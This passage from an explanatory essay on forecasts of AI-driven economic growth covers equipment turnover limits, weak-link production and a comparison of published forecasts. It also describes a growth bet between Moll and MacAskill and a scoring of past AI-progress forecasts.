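Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year would make output 1.8 to 2.1 times as large, between the results for the reorganisation cap and the turnover limit. After 30 years, output would be 9.5 times today's level under the turnover limit but only 3 times under the reorganisation cap. Even with no integration limit, investment would have to rise substantially, as the earlier arithmetic on capital showed.

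If owners also replaced equipment twice as fast, output after 15 years would be 3.2 times today's instead of 2.3. If turnover were as slow as it is for buildings, about 3 percent a year, output would be 2.1 times today's.

Loosening the reorganisation cap has a similarly large effect. Output would be 3 times today's if firms could reorganise every two and a half years, or 2.7 times if they still reorganised every five years but could gain 40 percent each time. With the gains measured in Indian textile plants and Portuguese manufacturers, it would be 1.6 and 1.2 times today's, respectively. The Portuguese figure is lower than the old growth trend would give, so a cap on the whole economy must allow gains of at least 10 percent every five years to be consistent with past growth.

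### When old equipment holds back new equipment

The turnover figures are based on the assumption that each machine contributes separately to output, but a new machine is often less useful when the one beside it is old. For example, a bakery that installs a faster packaging line still can't pack more than its old oven can bake.

Suppose half the machines in an economy have a productivity of 100 and the other half 300. If they work separately, their average productivity is 200. If production needs both kinds and σ is 0.5, overall productivity is

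1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/300) = 150

Applying this to the whole range of old and new equipment, with 5 percent of machines wearing out at random each year, lowers output after 15 years from 2.3 to 1.6 times today's. If σ is 0.3, it falls to 1.4 times, barely above the old trend. Growth in this case can never exceed

φσ/(1−σ)

where φ is the turnover rate. That is 5 percent a year if σ is 0.5, and 2.1 percent if σ is 0.3. Weak links between machines can therefore turn the delay from slow turnover into a permanent ceiling.

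The ceiling exists because random replacement leaves a few very old machines in place, and these hold back everything else. If owners replaced the oldest machines first, at the same overall rate, output would be 1.9 times today's with σ at 0.5 and 1.7 times with σ at 0.3. After 20 years every machine would date from the period of fast progress, and output would grow by 10 percent a year, as fast as the frontier. Real owners fall between these two cases, because they have good reason to replace whatever is limiting the plant's output, but it may be a building or a power connection that they cannot easily change.

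### What published forecasts assume

Two forecasts from 2024 show how much the assumptions matter. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Daron Acemoglu, and Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, used the same formula and reached very different conclusions. In essence it is

gain in TFP = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, but that firms would find it profitable in only 23 percent of those within ten years, or fewer than 5 percent of all tasks. Saving about 14 percent of costs on each would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed higher values, and their median estimate was a gain of about 0.7 percentage points every year. Both forecasts came before AI agents could do long pieces of work alone,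 so Acemoglu's assumptions in particular now look low.

Investment banks expected somewhat more. Goldman Sachs, for example, estimated that widespread adoption could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to a list of AI growth forecasts compiled by Cunningham (2025). The bank's figures imply a total gain of around 15 percent over roughly ten years. If adoption took 30 years instead, the same total gain would add less than half a point a year.

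In their three scenarios, Korinek and colleagues specify what AI can do separately from how much people use it, which makes the role of adoption especially clear. The fifth row of the table is calculated from their adoption curves, which are S-shaped like those for hybrid corn.

| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
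| How much of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks affected in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Time for adoption to go from 10 to 90% | 19 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth | 2.4% a year | 5.4% a year | 15.4% a year |

In mid-2026, AI could affect an estimated 14 percent of tasks, and people used it for an estimated tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The extreme scenario therefore requires that share to grow 21-fold in three and a half years. Its adoption speed is within the range for hybrid corn, which spread unusually fast. Adoption in the modest scenario takes 19 years, which is typical of past innovations. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but adoption stayed at the modest scenario's level, AI would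 affect 10 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than in the substantial scenario.

The gain in output also depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues assume a stronger response than past saving would suggest, because investors around the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it in a year or two. With a response one-third as strong, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent. With an unlimited supply of capital at today's rate of return, the gain is 43 percent. The scenarios leave out weak demand and rapid progress in robotics.

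The need for human supervision is another constraint. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a future in which AI works autonomously with one in which it remains a tool. Autonomous AI raises annual growth by 3.8 percentage points on average, assuming developers solve its safety problems. The median difference is only 2.6 points, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth pulls up the average.

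The next table lists each forecast with the constraint that does most to limit it.

| Forecast | Main constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Firms find few uses profitable within ten years | TFP 0.7% higher after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow path | Machines take over weak links gradually | Output 3–4% higher by 2040 |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same as Acemoglu's, but looser | About 0.7 points a year added to TFP growth |
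| Goldman Sachs | Adoption takes about ten years | 1.5 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Moll and Imas | Slow automation, human work and weak demand | 4–5% growth a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Physical work and the supply of capital | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
| Binder | Building energy supply after full automation | Energy output doubles in 2.4 to 6.7 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | The cost of AI workers and the saving rate | Over 30% a year is plausible |

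The forecasts near the bottom are mostly conditional. Binder, for example, calculates what would happen after full automation, while Acemoglu makes a forecast for a particular decade. Both could be right if full automation is a long way off.

Surveys suggest that few people expect a sharp acceleration soon. In results published in March 2026, the median respondent in each of five groups (economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public) expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, despite also expecting substantial advances in AI by 2030. Korinek and colleagues asked US adults about AI's abilities and use, rather than about growth, and put the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent by 2030, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 10 percent. The surveys covered different people at different times, but the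 gap suggests that many people do not connect what they expect of AI with what they expect of the economy.

### A bet on growth and a test of past forecasts

Moll has bet $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill that growth will stay below 15 percent a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which also cover larger bets among three other people. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. At these stakes, the bet favours MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is more than 20 percent.

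Under Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, MacAskill would win the bet in 2030, with growth of about 16 percent per person by the bet's measure. He would not win under any of the cases in the 15-year table, including the one with no integration limit. If growth were 12 percent a year until 2033, Moll would win the bet even though he and Imas would have been badly wrong about double-digit growth.

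Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

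These results make fast automation more believable, but they do not test growth forecasts. The quantities Todd scored include performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is closer to economic output than a test score is, but $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it is a cost to other businesses rather than an addition to GDP.
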